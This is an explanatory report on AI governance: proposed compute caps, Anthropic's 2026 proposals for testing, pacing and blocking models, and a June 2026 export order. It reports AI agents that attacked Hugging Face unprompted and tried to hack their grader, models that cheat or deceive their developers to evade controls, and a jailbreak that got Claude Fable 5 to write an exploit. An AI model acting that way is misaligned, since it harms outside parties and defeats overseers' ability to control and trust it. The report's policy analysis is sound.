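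The argument starts from the claim that nobody can yet show how to control AI systems much stronger than today's. An automated process shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers understand only a little of what those numbers do. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved even much easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and some models cheat on tasks or deceive users despite their developers' efforts. The MIRI researchers also cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

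Failures in today's models don't prove that stronger ones will be uncontrollable, but the case for caps requires only that no one has shown they can be controlled, and that is well supported. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. MIRI wants evidence of safety before anyone builds a stronger system, while Amodei argued for disclosure on the grounds that legislators should wait for evidence of danger.

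Some researchers hope that AI will soon do much of the safety research itself, in which case a short pause might be enough. MIRI researchers call this a gamble because an early system may not be capable enough to solve the safety problem, and they doubt that anyone could trust a more capable one before the problem was solved.

A government that accepts all this must still decide what to limit. The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and a test afterwards may come too late. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under great pressure to use it, and that someone may leak or steal it. A developer knows in advance roughly how much computation a training run will take, so a government can forbid the run before the model exists.

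The argument therefore relies on compute as a rough guide to a model's capability. Aguirre calls it "very imperfect", since compute only approximates capability, which only approximates risk. A thousandfold difference in compute almost certainly means a large difference in capability between models built with the same methods, but it is a much weaker guide for models built a year or two apart, as DeepSeek's cheap models showed.

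Officials also have to be able to count the chips. According to the MIRI authors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one, since a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24. The low ceiling leaves more margin for error about what is dangerous, but it requires inspectors to find clusters that the MIRI authors are not sure anyone can detect.

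Counting chips this closely also gives governments new power over companies and researchers. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance, though he would limit the monitoring to reports on how much the chips compute, without access to data or models. The MIRI authors concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but they think uncontrolled development is the greater danger to freedom because it could leave a handful of people in charge of a superintelligence.

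If these claims hold, a ceiling would delay the most dangerous systems and give researchers time to learn how to control them. The MIRI authors think this could take decades. They would lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve. In the meantime, people could keep using and studying existing models. The length of the delay would depend on how easily developers could make stronger models without exceeding the ceiling.

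### Better algorithms

Improving algorithms are the most serious problem for any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that a model which takes 10^26 FLOP today is too dangerous to build. Aguirre's ceiling would allow it. The MIRI ceiling would forbid it, but at that rate a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. The thousandfold gap between the two ceilings amounts to a little over six years of this progress.

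To keep the same degree of control, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to five after one year and less than one after three. Ordinary home computers would eventually exceed it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary arithmetic by a factor of 7.2 on its own, nearly two years' worth of progress at the average rate.

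Aguirre would lower the compute cap as methods improve, but he admits that this may not work for long. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given result has fallen 2.5-fold a year. If the most capable systems improve at the same rate, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The cost of a given amount of computing also falls by about 30% a year, so more buyers can afford to reach any fixed limit. Once the cap was no longer useful, he would turn to rules based on a model's abilities and risks.

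MIRI's proposed treaty would ban research on better training methods. MIRI thinks governments could enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It says such a ban would normally be a bad idea but sees no other way to make a compute cap last. MIRI is probably right about that, but a research ban has none of the practical advantages of a limit on chips.

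A cap might slow the research, which also needs chips. A ceiling on single runs would slow it only a little, because a company could use the same chips for thousands of small experiments. A freeze on data centres or a limit on total chips would slow it more.

### Training in many places at once

A developer might also split one large run among many small clusters, each too small to attract attention. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s each could reach the MIRI ceiling in 90 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 2,000 such clusters.

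The MIRI draft forbids this by treating chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, wherever they are, or if the connections between them are faster than 25 gigabits per second, well above an ordinary internet connection. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unmonitored cluster is another obstacle, because training a large model takes a lot of memory. The draft calculates that a single cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP using 8-bit numbers at half its peak speed, or nearly five years using the slower 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak speed.

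Aguirre proposes that each chip connect only to chips on an approved list. This would directly limit the size of a cluster, as long as nobody bypasses the restriction.

These replies depend on large models needing very fast connections for training, which Aguirre notes is true "at least currently". If engineers learn to train well over slow connections, the low ceiling would be the first to become hard to enforce, since hiding 20 small clusters is far easier than hiding 2,000.

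### Compute used after the initial training

Developers now spend much more computing power on a model after its initial training. Some of it goes into reinforcement learning, which both proposals count towards their ceilings. The rest goes into running the finished model for longer, so that it reasons at length or tries a problem many times before it answers. This longer running time can make a model more capable even if it stays under a training ceiling.

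The MIRI treaty does not limit this use of existing models. MIRI acknowledges this weakness and says that controlling such use would take more invasive measures. It wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous just to run.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to running models, but it is loose. A thousand copies of a model, each using 100 H100s, could work together on a single problem without exceeding it. A stricter limit would start to affect popular services unless it distinguished one large joint effort from millions of unrelated conversations, and that distinction is much harder to measure than total computation.

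### Moving abroad

A company could try to avoid an American compute cap by training its models in another country. Aguirre accepts that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving, so he wants the ban on superintelligence to be international. In the meantime, his chip locks would help because they would travel with the chips, and American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But the locks would not restrict chips that China designs and makes for itself.

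The Senate bill's export clause is meant to address relocation. If the bill became law, a company could not ship new American chips to a country that lacks similar laws and continue its work there, but it could still rent chips that were already abroad.

MIRI's proposed treaty would include as many countries as possible. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, while countries outside the treaty would lose access to chips and chipmaking machines. A country that kept developing superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt the project. It is doubtful that governments would carry out these threats against a major power.

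The MIRI paper estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China might hold for only a couple of years before a developer in a third country reached the same point, unless the two governments enforced it worldwide. The paper therefore concludes that the ceiling has to be global. Fetterman and Burgum object to an American pause because they expect it to give China the lead.

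## Blocking releases and slowing training: Anthropic's 2026 proposals

Amodei called for progressively stricter limits at home in three essays in 2026. In June he asked for compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he outlined a law that would let officials halt training and would make developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. He still did not want a domestic compute cap and said he preferred limits based on what a model can do.

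### Why disclosure was no longer enough

In the June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says policy can no longer rely on disclosure because "now the risks are clearly here". He thinks hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's lobbying in the states, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient safety measures" for the most powerful systems.

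Mythos was good evidence of the danger of cyberattacks. In June, Amodei was still forecasting the other dangers, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. His own rule was that legislators should target dangers once they become definite, and by that rule the case for compulsory testing was strongest for cyberattacks.

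His model for the new rules is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States. For now, he puts AI in the same class as cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could stop or reverse the release of any that failed. Either an agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would do the testing.

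Amodei also said that stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than airplanes. In June, he thought it was too early to design them.

### The June legislative proposal

Anthropic (2026) published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, with the essay. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At the efficiency assumed earlier, about 3,200 H100s, costing around $75 million, could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a company's size would often decide whether the rules applied. Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in revenue, though the magazine thought a handful of promising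 ones could reach that.

Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic had added cyber operations and automated research to the list it used in July 2025, and had removed chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days. These incidents would include a model deceiving its developer, outside of a test, to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Each company would also have to start working with an outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and explain in a published review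 where it disagreed. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random in important cases.

The framework is less definite about blocking power. Anthropic says there should be a way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, then offers legislators a set of options and adds that they could start with a lighter version. In the fullest option, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

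- The company has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use.

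Anthropic also suggests several protections against political favouritism. The agency might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. It would hold equally capable models to the same standards, and companies could quickly challenge its decisions in court. Under another option, the agency could block a model only if the company's own assessment had found a significant risk or the agency could show a fault in the model's evaluation. If an evaluator spent two months with a model and concluded that it was safe, the agency could not block it just because its own scientists thought the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. This would protect a company from an official who dislikes its politics, but it would also make the evaluator's judgement nearly final.

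The FAA has more power than the agency in Anthropic's framework would have. It certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground aircraft already in service. Anthropic's framework would require testing but give the agency only limited power to block releases. A company in good standing could release a model without an official's approval, and the agency would step in after a violation. The framework still asked for more than most states had been willing to enact. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation through June 2026, the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

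### The September call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two developments over the summer changed his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their performance.

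The Hugging Face attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic. The attack also gave him observed evidence of loss of control, which he had lacked in June.

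He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, or how well their behaviour matched their developers' intentions, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

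He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. He proposed three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to on its own, would place outside evaluators inside each company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

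In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they progress. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so this would need an antitrust waiver from the US government. Because laws take time, Amodei also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He considered this barely achievable.

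Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and said his company would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but doubted that research would slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address Amodei's first concern, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor.

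Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. Infobae saw a weakness in the plan because the only step Anthropic took alone was to let others watch the company, while any actual slowing depended on competitors and governments.

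### Five principles for a law

In the November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to frontier developers. He also described what Anthropic had begun to do without waiting for a law.

**Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally and when they release it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The June proposal already required regular risk reports to cover internal use, but only a release triggered a report on a particular model. Earlier assessments matter because someone can steal a model, or its developer can lose control of it, before any customer has used it. Companies would disclose serious incidents publicly but could limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.

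This principle is one of the less strict ones, since an assessment doesn't stop anything. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports it but thinks a company could easily game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under the testing and auditing proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, officials could block its release, internal use or training through a defined administrative procedure. This power is broader than the June version. The June framework concerned deployment and did not mention halting a training run. Amodei had also insisted in June that the power cover only four named risks, and "other areas of national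 security" is a much looser limit.

Every frontier developer would have to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators could not stop a release, so the measure is stronger than disclosure but weaker than the power to block. Its main effect would be to stop companies from choosing everything outsiders see.

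In October, for example, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding was important, and not obviously convenient for a company about to go public. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, which makes the finding hard for others to check. Thezvi also says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

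Amodei distinguishes AI that helps with research from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous for any company to attempt. To prevent it, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. It would also give people time to study the new model.

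Like a cap, a waiting period applies automatically, before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. It is milder than a cap because it restricts only one use of the model and then expires. It also departs from Amodei's earlier rule of waiting for evidence. He says that models cannot yet build their own successors but may be able to in the near future, so he is asking to restrict something that has not happened. METR's finding makes his forecast more credible, but a doubling of speed with people still in charge is some way from full automation.

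**Pacing by capability.** Under the last principle, the government could halt the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of ability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei proposes no figures. For example, the agency might decide that if a model can attack power grids unaided, its weights must be secure against theft by a foreign intelligence service. A developer whose model reached that level with only ordinary security would have to stop until its security met that standard.

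This is the strictest of the five principles, because a developer would know in advance that crossing the threshold without the safeguards could stop its work. Unlike a cap, it lets a developer continue by improving its safeguards. It also depends on measuring ability, which is harder than counting FLOP, and officials would have to test a model during training. Amodei welcomed an OpenAI proposal to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity can show whether one model is generally better than another, but it doesn't directly measure a model's ability to attack a power grid.

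Amodei added that federal law should mostly set a minimum, which the states could exceed. In June Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals, and then only on subjects Congress had expressly taken over. Diario TI, again relying on TechCrunch, mentions an October draft bill by Anthropic that would have overridden state laws. If that account is right, the company's lobbying conflicted with the position its chief executive took a few weeks later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, accused Anthropic more broadly on X of lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever it writes in its essays.

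Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law. He writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." A developer that passed every required test but ignored repeated warnings that criminals were using its model to hack hospitals could still lose a lawsuit brought by those hospitals.

### Limits on pace and limits on size

A training schedule shows how these proposals differ from a compute cap. Suppose a developer finishes training model A on 1 March, after using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It wants A to help design model B, which will use 2 × 10^27 FLOP and start training on 1 June. On the assumptions used earlier, training A takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days, and training B takes about 640,000 for the same period.

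| Rule | Training model A | A's work on model B before June | Training model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Allowed | 92 days | Allowed |
| MIRI ceiling, 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | None | Forbidden |
| Aguirre's ceiling, 10^27 FLOP | Allowed | 92 days | Forbidden unless cut by half |
| 14-day wait | Allowed | 78 days | Allowed |
| 60-day wait | Allowed | 32 days | Allowed |
| 90-day wait | Allowed | 2 days | Allowed |
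| Capability levels | Allowed if safeguards match | 92 days, if A passes | Allowed if safeguards match |

Aguirre's ceiling would stop B but let A start work on a smaller successor immediately. The waiting periods would be fairly mild in this schedule, because the developer could still train B at any size and on the planned date. People and older models could do the research in the meantime, so the developer would lose only the extra help that A could give.

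A waiting period between models matters much more if AI takes over most of the research. If each new model could design and train its successor in 30 days, and each used 10^26 FLOP, Aguirre's ceiling would allow all of them, and a developer could produce 12 generations a year. A 14-day wait between generations would reduce that to about eight, a 60-day wait to four, and a 90-day wait to three. However fast the research became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. A waiting period therefore loses less of its effect than a fixed compute cap as algorithms improve.

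But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation can improve. The agency would also have to decide when a model counts as "much more capable". Otherwise a developer could train a series of slightly better models and never trigger the wait.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company will still use the model for safety and security research if it judges internal use to be safe. Amodei admits that 14 days is far less than he wants the law to require, and says the company may lengthen the wait.

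The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the work is not good enough by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

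The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It also began training and running its most sensitive models only on clusters that few people can access.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay equals roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The net delay may be smaller, since better preparation could save time later.

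Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay as a risk to investors on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing. The newsletter concedes that a false statement there would have carried legal risk, which is a good reason to believe that the company did postpone something. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

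The newsletter's criticism of the 14-day rule is harder to answer. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and safety work overlaps with other research. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful for building its successor. Embedded evaluators could check how the company classifies its research if they had enough access to the work.

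### Objections

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but had not discussed how to control the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argued that rules aimed only at companies rich enough to hire many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and keep others out. Anthropic's June framework includes protections against officials who misuse their power. Le Pogam's concern about officials applies more to the November proposals, because they would give officials more decisions, including when to halt training, how long to extend a wait and where to set the capability levels.

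His second argument is weaker when applied to the waiting period. If the law followed Anthropic's version, which applies to models that advance the frontier, a company that was behind could keep using its newest model without a wait, so the rule would mostly slow the leaders. It would also do little good if only one of the leaders followed it. Google, for example, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

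Some conservatives think the rules would increase Anthropic's power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that outside auditors would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to the company, so the rules would give Anthropic's friends control over its competitors. The small number of qualified evaluators makes this a reasonable concern, but sharing Anthropic's views about AI risk doesn't prove that the company controls them. The June framework would require evaluators to certify their independence and suggests paying them from a common industry fund. Random assignment would also help, but only if there were enough evaluators with different backgrounds.

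Critics on the other side want to ban AI above a certain level of ability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts expected Amodei's plan would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to his bill with Senator Sanders that would do so.

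Amodei rejects a pause or a ban because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed that. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he was wrong. He also wants to know whether Amodei would support a pause that included every country, since the fear of authoritarian states would not be a reason to refuse one.

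## The June 2026 order: export law applied to Anthropic's own models

On 10 June 2026, Amodei published his proposal to give the government power to block dangerous AI. It went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

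### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

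Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and about a day of tense calls followed. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to a Politico report quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic did not mention a request to withdraw the model in its public statement that night.

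The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain what the danger was. Sacks later said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

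Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws.

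Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But Lutnick's letter offered no evidence to set against them.

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, and customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

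By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. No American law required approval before a model's release, but Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

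Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

### When an answer counts as an export

Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". If a German engineer on a work visa reads a controlled chip design in California, the law treats the design as if the company had sent it to Germany. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

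BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, without adding the technology to its public list. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

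Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice for an order that also covered Canadians and Japanese.

A harder problem is whether using a model amounts to receiving its technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control:

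- **The weights.** These are clearly technology, so showing them to a foreign employee could be a deemed export. Customers never receive them.
- **Particular answers.** Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but a translated email would not.
- **Any use of the model.** This is what Lutnick restricted, and it has the weakest legal support.

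BIS had long treated cloud computing as outside its rules. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those rules to remote access.

The government's best answer is that access may in effect give away the technology if a foreign laboratory can train a good copy of Fable on Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic had warned about this for months. But the Harvard essay points out that engineers can also reconstruct source code, laboriously, from the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule still excludes that version. By this analogy, the possibility of distillation doesn't make every conversation with a model an export.

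The withdrawn Diffusion Rule would have given Commerce a stronger legal basis for controlling model weights, because it created a control category for them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the June order in federal court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### How a ban on foreigners reached Americans

The order left American citizens in the United States free to use both models. Anthropic cut off their access because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

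Even a good check for foreign persons would have left Anthropic exposed. If 60 million foreign persons tried to use a model and the check stopped 99% of them, 600,000 would still get in, and each could be an unlicensed export. Blocking all users abroad would not have been enough either, because the order covered foreign persons in the United States, such as a French student in Boston. Anthropic also can't identify every person who uses its models through a business customer. If an American bank connects Fable to its internal software, Anthropic sees requests from the bank without knowing which employee typed them.

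A full shutdown was less clearly necessary for Mythos 5, which had only a short list of partners. The June 26 arrangement showed that access by named organisations could work, but it also exempted their foreign employees. Anthropic had no power to grant that exemption itself, and nobody could have vetted every partner's staff on a Friday evening.

R Street, a think tank critical of the order, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. That is true of published weights, which anyone can copy, but less true of a model that runs only on servers its developer controls, as Fable's withdrawal within hours showed. The government could easily make Anthropic shut the service down, but Anthropic had no easy way to block only foreigners.

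### The order beside Amodei's proposal

Officials could take a commercial model off the market under either the order or the blocking power that Amodei proposed, taken together with the options in the framework Anthropic published alongside his essay. The order and the proposal differ on nearly everything else.

| | Proposed blocking power | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research | A reported jailbreak and, officials say, Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model |
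| Evidence | The company's risk report and an evaluator's published review | None in the letter |
| Independent testing | A qualified evaluator with enough time and access | Amazon's report and an unpublished government assessment |
| Scope | Deployment of the dangerous model | All use abroad or by foreign persons, however harmless |
| Equal treatment | Same standards for equally capable models | Two models from one company |
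| Appeal | Quick challenge in court; under one option, the agency must sue first | A licence application to Commerce, or an ordinary lawsuit |

Amazon was an outside party, but as a major investor it could hardly certify its independence under Anthropic's framework. Its financial interest makes the finding more believable in one respect, because Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown, but doesn't make the flaw any more serious.

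Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said such letters don't require one. Four House members, two from each party, had already written to ask whether the law on emerging technology required an interagency review and public notice. They also asked whether Commerce had tested competing models against the same standard and given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

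The order has one advantage over Amodei's scheme, which is speed. Loveless writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that the strongest case for the government is that it should stop a possible export first and settle the technical argument later. If a jailbreak let strangers attack hospitals, an agency that had to win a lawsuit before acting might act too late. But a fast order needs a review soon afterwards, and Lutnick's letter left the restriction in force until he chose to lift it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a permanent review agency with emergency powers written for AI, so that officials have an option between doing nothing and ordering a worldwide shutdown.

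### Did Anthropic ask for this?

In *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) goes through Amodei's proposal clause by clause and concludes that Anthropic got what it wanted. The government blocked a model over a cybersecurity risk after a third-party assessment. Amodei had also insisted on protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which SE Gyges says the courts already provide.

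The last step is the weakest. SE Gyges writes that Anthropic had never, to his knowledge, proposed protections beyond ordinary law, but the framework released with Amodei's essay did propose them. It also called for independent evaluators and a published review, and a private report from an investor meets neither requirement. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute, so it didn't need Amodei's permission anyway.

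Yao Xu and Guo Borui make a broader version of the argument in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They think Anthropic tied itself to American national-security strategy partly to repair its relations with the Trump administration, then found that this did not exempt it from the state's controls. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic had asked for a stronger BIS, and in December 2025 Chhabra had urged the government to consider keeping Chinese companies off American frontier models. Anthropic wanted those restrictions aimed at China, but BIS could use the same kind of letter against an American company's customers.

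Anthropic's own objection to the order was about procedure. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That is consistent with what Amodei wrote on 10 June, and the record supports Anthropic on procedure. Without the government's assessment, it is harder to judge whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify some intervention.

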